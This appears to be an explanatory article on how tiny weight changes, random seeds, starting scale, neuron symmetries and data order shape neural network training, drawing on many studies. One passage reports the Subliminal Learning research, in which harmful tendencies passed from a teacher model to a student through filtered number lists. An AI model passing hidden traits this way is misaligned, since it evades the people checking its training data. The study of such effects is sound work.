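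They measured the size of each change relative to the size of the network's starting weights. For its direction, they used either a gradient from a random minibatch, as if the copy had taken an extra training step, or random noise. In the main experiments, they trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps.

At the start of training, a change of 0.01% in the weights was enough to produce a large barrier. A change of that scale to just one weight was also enough, even though it was smaller than the noise that graphics processors normally introduce. But by step 125, only 0.5% of the way through training, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only a change of about 10% of the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier.

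The direction of a change also mattered less at the start of training than later. Both kinds of change produced high barriers in a new network, which suggests that early sensitivity depends mainly on the network's state. Later, the network was more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a result for one kind of noise may not hold for another.

The barriers could have arisen only because the copies' neurons were in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this with matching algorithms, which reorder one network's neurons to line them up with the other's, and the barriers didn't come down. The algorithms are approximate and could have missed a better match, but in earlier work the same kind of matching had lowered barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. The copies also differed in the patterns of activity in their last layers, and this difference grew with the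 barrier. These results make a real difference in function more likely than a mere reordering of neurons, but they don't prove it.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* describes two 14-layer networks that started out identical except for one bit in one weight, which was −0.0066514308 in one network and −0.0066514313 in the other. Their accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. The researchers also measured disagreement, the share of test images on which two networks give different top answers. Across many runs with one-bit changes, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when the researchers let every source of randomness vary.

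*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* repeats the test with a slightly larger nudge, multiplying one random starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the nudged network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the number format of the first step, had a similar effect. In short runs, the nudge had less effect than a new seed, producing 7.0–7.5% disagreement compared with about 8.5%. Nudges made earlier in training had larger final effects.

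| Test | Network and data | Disagreement after a tiny change to one weight | Disagreement with new random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Same | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Same | Small network, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* | ResNet, CIFAR-10, 128 epochs | 5.14% | 5.19% |

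The two papers are less consistent with each other, and with the barrier experiments, on when a run is sensitive. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, the researchers also trained networks identically before switching on the randomness. Accuracy varied almost as much between runs when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it was there from the start, and they concluded that the start of training is not particularly sensitive. By epoch 50, a network like those Frankle and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 would long since have settled on a basin.

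The two findings are compatible if a basin can contain many different networks. Frankle and colleagues measured barriers, whereas the later randomness in this experiment affected accuracy. Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still differ in their internal activity and on individual examples. Training can therefore determine a run's basin early and its exact predictions much later.

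### Settings that raise or lower the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues reran their experiment with different training settings. The most stable network was shallower and wider than the standard one, with a similar number of weights. They suggest this is because very wide networks train more like linear models. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training also helped. Warm-up is the opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone but didn't remove the barriers for changes made at the start of training.

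The growth rule may explain why warm-up helps only partly. A lower learning rate prevents overshooting but only slows the growth of differences on a ridge. With η = 0.05, the copies in the two-valley example still separate, but they take about 283 steps instead of 145.

Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size based on past gradients, made training less stable than plain gradient descent. Kwok and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the effects of batch size and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They report in the main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but in the appendix they report the reverse for both.

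### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a new task, so it starts from weights that already have structure. If sensitivity falls as training proceeds, fine-tuning should be stable, and Kwok and colleagues found that it was for small image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changing the starting weights by up to 1% of their size produced no measurable barrier. Fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 was slightly less stable.

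Language models gave mixed results. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems, and it too was less stable after more original training. They suspect that long training fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle.

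Higher barriers did not mean worse models. On QNLI, one of the two tasks, the last BERT checkpoint reached 91% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84% for the earliest. The barriers matter more for merging two fine-tuned copies than for getting one good model.

### Tests on language models in 2026

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, changed one weight in small language models by the smallest possible amount and trained the models for 1,221 steps. Some were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Others were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts.

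In 32-bit arithmetic, the nudged dense models picked a different most likely token 14% of the time, against 34% for a new seed. There was no barrier between them and the original, so they shared a basin with it and still disagreed. The nudged mixture-of-experts models differed 31.5% of the time, also against 34% for a new seed. These runs were short, and short runs also weakened the effect of a nudge in image classifiers, so longer training might bring the dense models closer to the seed level. Lower precision did bring a dense model closer. In a 16-bit format, changing how the work was divided among processes moved it 0.58 times as far as a new seed did, compared with 0.12 times in 32-bit.

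Xin traced the difference to the router. When two experts have almost equal scores for a token, a rounding error can change which one receives it. The chosen expert learns from that token and the other doesn't, so a tiny difference becomes a sizeable one in a single step. In the first 16 steps, almost all the choices that flipped were near-ties. Here too, a nudge at 10% of training changed the final model substantially, while one at 84% barely changed it.

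Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a less orderly pattern in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a 77-million-weight language model for 5,000 steps, changed the weights at various checkpoints by about one part in 100,000, and then trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same data. After a change at step 2,000, the copies disagreed on 35.7% of their top predictions 200 steps later, although their losses were nearly equal. After the same change at step 4,000, they disagreed on 1–1.5% even after 1,000 steps. With two other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

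So a language model's sensitivity can peak in the middle of a run rather than fall steadily from the start. This doesn't directly contradict Kwok and colleagues, who used a different kind of network and measured barriers at the end of training rather than disagreement soon after the change.

Two checkpoints with identical weights can take different next steps in training if their optimiser states differ. The optimiser in these runs was a version of Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Small changes to those averages separated the copies about as much as changes to the weights did. A complete record therefore has to include the optimiser's state.

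The effect was much weaker in a larger model. When Liu and colleagues continued training an OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights, small changes altered about 2.3% of its top predictions. Even so, about a third of its longer greedy outputs changed, because one different token affects all the text after it. The model had already been through a full training run, so its size may not be the reason for its stability. None of these experiments used a much larger model, so it is still unclear how sensitive the biggest commercial models are.

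### Is training chaotic?

Kwok and colleagues describe the opening of training as "chaotic" and call their result the butterfly effect. In mathematics, chaos has a stricter meaning: nearby trajectories separate exponentially, on average, for as long as the system runs, while staying within a bounded region. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate:

λ = lim (t → ∞) (1/t) ln(δ_t / δ_0)

for a gap δ_0 small enough to stay small throughout. A positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. The two-valley example isn't chaotic, because once a copy has settled, each step shrinks small gaps by a fifth, which makes λ about −0.22. Yet two starts 0.000002 apart can finish 2 apart. One ridge is enough for extreme sensitivity, with no chaos in the strict sense.

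Kwok and colleagues tracked the barrier and the distance between copies throughout training, and neither showed sustained exponential growth. The curves for small and large initial changes were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas under the linear rule a change ten times as large would produce a gap ten times as large. In the fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, making the initial change a thousand times larger increased the final distance only from 39.4 to 40.4.

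A likely explanation is that the linear rule holds only while the gap is tiny, and that the gap soon grows large enough for other effects to dominate. Xin's figures, which use the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are), fit this. After a change in how the work was divided, the divergence rose from about 0.000000004 at step 8 to 0.02 at step 64, an average of 32% per step. Over the remaining 1,157 steps, it rose only 14-fold, to 0.28. This looks like a short burst of roughly exponential growth followed by levelling off, although there are too few readings to establish the exact shape of the curve.

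Training can fairly be called chaotic in the sense that approximate knowledge of the starting weights may not be enough to predict which solution a run will reach. An exact replay still gives the same weights, though, and some things about the result can be forecast even without one. Xin's nine runs with different divisions of work finished with losses between 4.576 and 4.610, a narrower range than four new seeds produced. The copies also end up with something in common. The barrier between a nudged mixture-of-experts model and the original was about an eighth of the barrier between two seeds.

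## What the starting weights leave behind

Two runs with different seeds usually start from unrelated weights and finish with weights that also look unrelated. Some of the difference is only in which neuron computes what, which doesn't affect the network's overall function, but some of it can change that function. In language models, researchers can still detect traces of the starting weights after ten billion tokens of training.

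### Why training starts from random weights

If all the neurons in a hidden layer start with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, they give the same value for every input. They also contribute to the error in the same way, so they get the same gradient. The optimiser therefore makes the same change to each of them, and they stay identical throughout training. A layer of 500 such neurons can do no more than a single neuron with larger outgoing weights.

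Random starting weights keep the neurons in a layer from staying identical, which engineers call symmetry breaking. For example, one neuron happens to respond slightly more to vertical edges, so the gradient pushes it further that way while its neighbours move towards something else. The recipe doesn't assign these roles. The starting weights of every neuron in a layer usually come from the same distribution, so a run that ends with neuron 3 detecting vertical edges and neuron 8 detecting horizontal ones is exactly as likely as a run that ends with their roles swapped.

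### Reordered neurons

Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function, as long as their connections move with them. The small network in the forward-pass example had hidden units with incoming weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −1), and its outputs had weights (1, 3), (0.5, −1) and (0, 2). Swapping the hidden units changes the hidden values for the input (1, 2) from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the output weights become (3, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (2, 0). The outputs are still 2, 1 and 0.

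For a whole layer, let W₁ be the incoming weights, b₁ the biases (constants that each neuron adds to its total) and W₂ the outgoing weights. A permutation matrix P puts the neurons in a new order:

W₁′ = P W₁,  b₁′ = P b₁,  W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, and each layer can be reordered independently. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3,498 equivalent versions of a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10^55,109 of a ResNet-50. Both numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is at most about 10^82.

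Two runs may therefore have learned nearly the same thing with their neurons in a different order. To test this, Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the neurons of one trained network to match another's as closely as possible, then measured the loss barrier between the two networks. One of their methods pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same examples. Another, weight matching, uses only the weights and reorders the neurons to bring the two sets of weights as close together as possible. For one layer at a time, this is a standard assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and computers solve it quickly. But reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, and finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method. Their algorithm instead reorders one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

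For classifiers of handwritten digits, matching removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, networks of standard width kept a barrier, but it shrank as the layers got wider and reached zero for wide ResNets. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%. Matching failed for networks early in training, so the common basin seems to appear only as training proceeds.

These experiments support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions found by gradient descent would share one basin if their neurons were in the right order. The conjecture is nearly impossible to refute for a large network, because a search can't try every order and may have missed the right one. The restriction to solutions found by training is necessary because the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a common basin. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed sets of weights by hand that solve a task but that no reordering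 can connect.

A low barrier is also weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that the average of two sufficiently wide networks performs as well as the originals without any reordering. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports an explanation from other recent work, that very wide layers leave room for the two networks to use almost separate directions, so their average behaves like an ensemble, which combines two sets of predictions. If that is right, two wide networks can have a low barrier between them even if they have learned different features.

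Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have many symmetries besides reordering. The heads in each attention layer, which look up information from other tokens in parallel, can trade places. Inside a head, one matrix produces queries and another produces keys, and only their product matters, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse transpose leaves the head's output unchanged. The residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, can also be rotated if every layer's weights are rotated to match. Some designs for encoding word positions restrict these freedoms, but infinitely many weight settings still produce the same function.

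In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found that reordering alone often left barriers between separately trained transformers. With the wider set of transformations, they got low or zero barriers between pairs of image classifiers and between pairs of GPT-2 models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) transformed both networks instead of one, and used gradient descent to choose transformations that lower the loss on the line between the two networks. They report nearly zero barriers for language models with 160 million weights and small ones for models with billions.

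These transformations don't change what either network computes, so a large part of the distance between two runs must come from a difference in coordinates. For the same reason, they can't remove a difference in behaviour. Xin's nudged dense models shared a basin with the original even before any matching, but still made different predictions.

### A quantity that gradient descent conserves

In the two-weight network, the difference between the squared weights keeps its starting value, and a short calculation explains why. Call the weights u and v, take the loss L = (uv − 1)²/2 and write r = uv − 1 for the error. Under continuous gradient descent, the limit of very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

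du/dt = −r v,  dv/dt = −r u

Then u² changes at the rate 2u × (−rv) = −2ruv, and v² changes at the same rate, 2v × (−ru) = −2ruv. So u² − v² never changes.

Starting at (1, 0) fixes u² − v² at 1. The only nearby point where this holds and uv = 1 is about (1.27, 0.79), so training ends there, whereas the start at (2, 0) led to (2.06, 0.49). Someone who saw only the final weights could calculate u² − v² and so learn its value at the start, but no test of the network's outputs would reveal it.

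### When the starting scale changes the function

A slightly larger model behaves differently. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squares:

f(x) = Σ β_i x_i, where β_i = p_i² − q_i²

The weights, p_i and q_i, all start at the same value α. Every β_i therefore starts at zero, so the untrained model outputs zero for every input, whatever α is.

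Suppose a model with two inputs is trained on a single example, with input (2, 1) and target 2. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit it perfectly. Continuous gradient descent from α = 0.01 ends at about (0.995, 0.010), a sparse solution that relies almost entirely on one input. From α = 0.1 it ends at (0.952, 0.097), and from α = 10 it ends at (0.800, 0.400), where both coefficients are substantial. Given the new input (0, 1), the model that started at α = 0.01 outputs 0.010 and the one that started at α = 10 outputs 0.400.

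Each weight grows in proportion to its current size, because the slope of p² is 2p. Weights that start small have to multiply many times over to fit the example. The input to p₁ is twice as large as the input to p₂, so p₁ grows at twice the rate, increasing about a hundredfold while p₂ increases tenfold. By then p₁ accounts for nearly all of the fit. Weights that start large need to change by only a fraction of a per cent, which is too little for the difference in growth rates to compound, so the coefficients end up in the same 2:1 ratio as the inputs.

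Woodworth and colleagues proved that, in general for this model, training selects the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients as α approaches zero, and the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients as α grows. A recipe that omits the starting scale therefore leaves open which solution training finds, as well as which weights represent it. Recipes usually specify the scale, however, so only the individual random values depend on the seed.

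### How long the starting scale matters

In real networks, how much the scale of the starting weights matters depends heavily on how the network is trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the random starting weights of ResNet-9 image classifiers by factors between 0.1 and 2.5 and trained ten seeds at each scale on CIFAR-10. They averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, then took the gap between the best and worst scales.

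With stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the plain rule applied to minibatches), a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Every scale reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, so the gap did not appear in the training results. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged, so too little training did not explain it.

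| Training settings (ResNet-9, batch size 128) | Gap in test accuracy between scales, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay), learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 |
| Muon (a newer optimiser), learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
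| Well-tuned SGD, with momentum, weight decay and augmentation | 0.0 |

The well-tuned SGD recipe also gave the study's best accuracy, 94.2%. So the large gap comes from an unusually gentle form of SGD, which Das and colleagues chose as a diagnostic case.

They explain the results with three "clocks", each of which adds up a different influence over the steps k of a run:

T_SGD = (1/b) Σ η_k²,  T_L2 = λ Σ η_k,  T_adapt = Σ η_k

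Here b is the batch size, η_k is the learning rate at step k, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The starting scale should matter less as the relevant clock advances.

The two-weight network shows where the formulas come from. With a finite step size η, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r². From (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the difference falls only from 4 to about 3.94, because the error r soon vanishes. Minibatches keep the error fluctuating, with a variance that falls as the batch size b grows, so the difference keeps shrinking at a rate proportional to η²/b. A penalty on large weights directly multiplies the difference by about 1 − 2λη per step. Adam rescales the gradients of u and v separately, so the rates of change of u² and v² no longer cancel, and the difference can change in proportion to η rather than η².

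By this account, 300 epochs of gentle SGD advance the clock to only 0.0007, and 5,000 epochs to 0.012, which fits the finding that longer training did not close the gap. The account also explains why large batches preserve the influence of the starting weights, because they weaken the noise and allow fewer steps in a fixed number of epochs.

The clocks are less reliable for predicting how much of the gap will remain. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the SGD clock reaches 4.7 and 9.7 points of the gap remain. In one setting with a penalty on large weights, the penalty's clock also reaches 4.7, but less than one point remains. Das and colleagues proved the formulas only for simple linear networks, so they present them as a way to organise their results. All their experiments used one family of image classifiers on one data set, and they leave language models to future work.

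Even a gap of zero doesn't mean training always produces the same network. The measure compares average accuracy at different scales, so it would be zero even if all 250 runs produced different networks, as long as the average accuracy was the same at every scale. The CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds had the same starting scale and nearly the same accuracy, yet they disagreed on some test images. A recipe can remove the effect of the scale while the individual random values still affect which images the network gets wrong.

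### Traces of the seed in language models

An untrained transformer already predicts some tokens more often than others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the most likely next token for each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a model with no preference would rank each token first about 0.002% of the time. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, the same token came first for 10.2% of the sequences with one random seed, and a different token came first for 6.35% with another. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where the most frequent token came first for only 0.06–0.09% of the sequences, so its strength depends a lot on the architecture.

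The cause is an asymmetric activation function in each layer. Functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, produce outputs with a positive average. The next set of random weights turns that average into a direction that is the same for every input but different for every seed. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, one such layer gives the outputs for two unrelated inputs an average cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32 (0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction). With tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, the similarity stays at zero. Attention strengthens the effect because it averages over many tokens, which cancels their individual differences but keeps the shared direction. In a test with 128 tokens, one averaging step raised the similarity from 0.31 to 0.98. The token to which the model gives the highest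 probability is then usually the one that best matches this shared direction.

Training on text overrides these preferences in the model's visible predictions, but a weak correlation with the untrained model remains in the last hidden layer. Li and colleagues built a test called SeedPrint to detect it. They feed the same random inputs to two models and find the positions in the hidden layer with the highest average values in both. They then check whether the two models' values at each of these positions rise and fall together across the inputs. If the correlations are higher than noise would produce (p < 0.01), they conclude that the models have a common origin.

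To isolate the effect of the seed, the researchers trained four small models with different starting weights on the same ten billion tokens in the same order. Even after this identical training, the test matched each model to its own starting weights, with p-values between 0.0000000004 and 0.0006. It did not match any model to another's starting weights, and the lowest p-value among those comparisons was 0.035.

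The test also linked LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, to versions that other groups had trained further on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens. The p-value for the 500-billion-token version, Code Llama, was 0.002, not far below the threshold. These comparisons start from a finished model, so they show that its ancestry can still be detected after further training, but not that a trace of the original random weights survived. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found a more direct sign of ancestry, which is that models trained further from a base model kept its neuron order. The similarity between their attention weights and the base model's was at least 0.999, but fell to between 0.07 and 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the heads.

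A seed fingerprint identifies where a model came from but is of very little use for predicting what it will do. Each correlation is small, so the test has to combine many of them to give a result. Nobody has shown that knowing which token the untrained model favours helps predict anything about the trained model's answers.

Some features of an untrained transformer are the same for every seed. Attention in an untrained model averages over all the tokens so far, so its output has more variance at the first token than at any later one. Li and colleagues argue that this leads to attention sinks, where trained models direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is. When they rescaled the outputs of attention to even out the variance, a small model trained from scratch had almost no sinks and predicted text about as well as one without the rescaling. But the rescaling stayed in place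 throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's initial state.

### Traits that pass between models with the same start

Shared starting weights can also affect what one model learns from another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The same method passed on harmful tendencies from a model that had been trained to have them.

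The effect generally disappeared when the "teacher" and the "student" came from different base models. This is strong evidence that the numbers don't contain a hidden reference to owls, because any capable model could have picked up such a reference.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that suggests why a common start matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start at θ_0, and that training has moved the teacher by a small amount δ. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

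Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is δ·Δ = η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a meaningless one, can move the student in the direction of the teacher's change but never against it. If the student and teacher start from different weights, that accounts for most of the difference between their outputs, and the argument fails.

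They confirmed this with small classifiers of handwritten digits, where the shared starting weights were random. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to copy a few extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It still recognised more than half of the test digits, but only if it had the same starting weights as the teacher. The proof covers a single small step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will pass during a long training run. It does establish that the effect of a data set can depend on the weights of the model that learns from it, which inspecting the data alone would not reveal.

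### Starting weights learned from other tasks

Random starting weights contain no knowledge of the task. Replacing them with weights that contain such knowledge can make a far larger difference than changing the seed. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used meta-learning to find such weights for 430 models of four architectures. Their program tries a set of starting weights on a small task, takes one training step, and measures the loss on new examples. It then adjusts the starting weights to reduce this loss, and repeats this over thousands of tasks.

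In one test, the models had to learn a rule such as "red and not square" from ten labelled objects. From random starting weights, accuracy after 200 steps ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or as strings of bits. From meta-learned weights, it ranged only from 93.5% to 94.7% after a single step. The difference was even larger for recognising handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, with 20 characters to tell apart and five examples of each:

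| Architecture | Accuracy from random starting weights, 200 steps | Accuracy from meta-learned starting weights, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (designed for images) | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| Plain multilayer network | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |
| LSTM (designed for sequences) | 8.3% | 26.0% |

With random starting weights, the convolutional network performed far better than the transformer, but with learned starting weights the transformer performed almost as well. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that the architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights. However, their method also learned a separate step size for each weight, so the improvement can't be attributed to the starting weights alone. The LSTM's poor result shows that the architecture still matters for some tasks.

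Learned starting weights can also do harm on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers meta-trained models to learn remainders for divisors from 1 to 20, then tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. Every architecture failed. The meta-trained LSTM that read numbers as bits had a mean squared error of 113 after seeing noisy answers for all 100 inputs, while the same architecture reached 22 from random weights after ten steps. The learned starting weights had prepared the LSTM to fit patterns like those of the smaller divisors, and it kept producing them even when the examples clearly followed a different pattern.

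## What the order of the training data changes

Two training runs can start from the same weights and use the same examples but finish with different weights because the examples came in a different order. Each gradient step depends on the current weights, so an early example affects the update made from every later one.

### Two steps in either order

Two operations commute if swapping them makes no difference, as with adding 3 and adding 5. Gradient steps generally don't commute. Take two minibatches, A and B, whose gradients at the current weights θ are g_A and g_B, and whose curvature matrices are H_A and H_B. A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. This changes the gradient for B, which is now approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two possible orders therefore lead to:

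A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same, so the difference between the two results is

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

plus smaller terms in η³ and beyond.

For a single weight, let L_A = (w − 1)²/2 and L_B = 2(w + 1)², and start at w = 0 with η = 0.1. At w = 0, the gradients of L_A and L_B are −1 and 4 respectively, and their curvatures are 1 and 4. If the first step uses A, w moves to 0.1, where the gradient of L_B is 4.4, and the second step takes w to −0.34. If the first step uses B, w moves to −0.4, where the gradient of L_A is −1.4, and the second step takes w to −0.26. The formula gives 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08, which is exactly the difference between the two final weights because these losses have constant curvature.

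The later minibatch has more influence here. Training on B last leaves the weight closer to −1, where B's loss is zero, and training on A last leaves it closer to +1.

### When the order stops mattering

The sum of the two losses has a single minimum, at w = −0.6. If training keeps repeating A then B with η = 0.1, the weight at the end of each pass settles at −0.739, compared with −0.565 for B then A. With η = 0.01, these values are −0.613 and −0.597. The gap shrinks with the learning rate, and if the rate falls to zero slowly enough, both orders end at −0.6.

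In linear regression with more weights than examples, the order of the examples can have no effect on the final weights. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of the inputs. Only one such combination fits all the examples. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), both with target 2. Infinitely many sets of three weights fit them, but repeated training from zero converges to (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) in either order, as long as the steps aren't too large. The learning rate doesn't need to shrink, because both gradients are zero at the solution. Other starting weights can lead to a different solution, but the order doesn't affect that solution either.

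### When it keeps mattering

Large networks rarely meet these conditions. Their loss has many valleys, and in the earlier two-valley example, two copies that started 0.000002 apart finished in different valleys. Swapping A and B moved the weight 40,000 times that distance. If a swap puts two runs on opposite sides of a ridge, lowering the learning rate afterwards won't bring them back together.

Language models also typically see most of their pretraining text only once. After one pass over A and B, the weight is at −0.34 or −0.26, and there is no second pass to bring it closer to −0.6.

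Even after many passes, the two orders can give different results if the learning rate falls too fast. If it starts at 0.1 and halves after every pass, training settles at about −0.46 with one order and −0.40 with the other, because the steps become too small to reach the minimum or close the gap between the two runs.

A falling learning rate can also shift the greater influence from the later minibatch to the earlier one. With η = 0.1 for the first step and 0.01 for the second, A then B ends at 0.056 and B then A ends at −0.386. Whether it helps to put important data last therefore depends partly on the learning-rate schedule.

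### Separating order from starting weights

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times, using separate random seeds for data order and starting weights to separate their effects. On each of three small language tasks, they ran every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders. On a larger task, they used 15 of each. Only the 2,048 weights in the new final layer, out of 340 million in the model, started at random values. The rest came from the same pretrained model in every run.

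| Task | Spread of scores when only the order varies | When only the start varies | When both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (spotting paraphrases) | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| SST (judging sentiment, the larger task) | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 |

The spreads are average standard deviations, on each task's own scale. Data order and random start contributed about equally, even though the random start covered so few weights. If their effects simply added together, fixing either one would cut the spread by about 30%, but on MRPC this cut the spread by only 3–5%. So most of the variation probably came from particular combinations of start and order, or from other randomness such as dropout. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning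 Generalization*, likewise found that a start that worked well with one data order did not reliably work well with others.

Some seeds were better than others on average. On the three small tasks, the best and worst starting weights differed more in performance than the best and worst data orders, while on SST the data orders differed more. Dodge and colleagues suggest this is because SST is larger, so there are more examples to reorder and more training steps for the weights to move away from where they started.

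Two later experiments also found that data order and starting weights had effects of similar size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to rank the two sources. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that order and starting weights had similar effects on out-of-distribution accuracy, and that neither affected accuracy on familiar kinds of input.

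The main resource for full-scale pretraining is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which retrained Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. It also includes three runs at the 160-million size that vary only the data order and three that were supposed to vary only the starting weights. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new order also changes which texts share a sequence.

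Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used these runs to ask which texts move a model towards its final weights θ_T. They define the influence of a training step as the reduction in squared distance to those weights:

influence at step t = |θ_T − θ_t|² − |θ_T − θ_(t+1)|²

Nishida and colleagues then estimated each text's influence from saved checkpoints. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, texts about science and computing were common among the least influential early in training, and literature became more common among them later. The broad patterns at a given model size mostly held across seeds, except in one run of a 410-million-weight model where training had gone wrong. In the runs that varied starting weights and data order separately, the three models with different starting weights gave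 very similar results, while one of the three with different data orders deviated slightly more. The researchers concluded that influence may be somewhat more sensitive to data order than to starting weights.

That comparison now looks unreliable, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released "starting weights" models had not used different starting weights. If those models had the same starting weights and data order, their close agreement doesn't show how much the starting weights matter. This does not affect the evidence that the broad patterns survive a new data order. The influence score also depends heavily on which weights are chosen as the endpoint. When Nishida and colleagues measured distance to the weights at step 30,000 instead of the final ones, the new ranking of texts had a correlation of −0.55 with the original.

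For a proper comparison, Tang and colleagues trained two new models with the same data order but different starting weights. They used these models in a version of the subliminal-learning experiment with animal preferences and number lists. They then counted how many students had a stronger preference than every control student, whose numbers came from a teacher without the preference.

| What the Pythia teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
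|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
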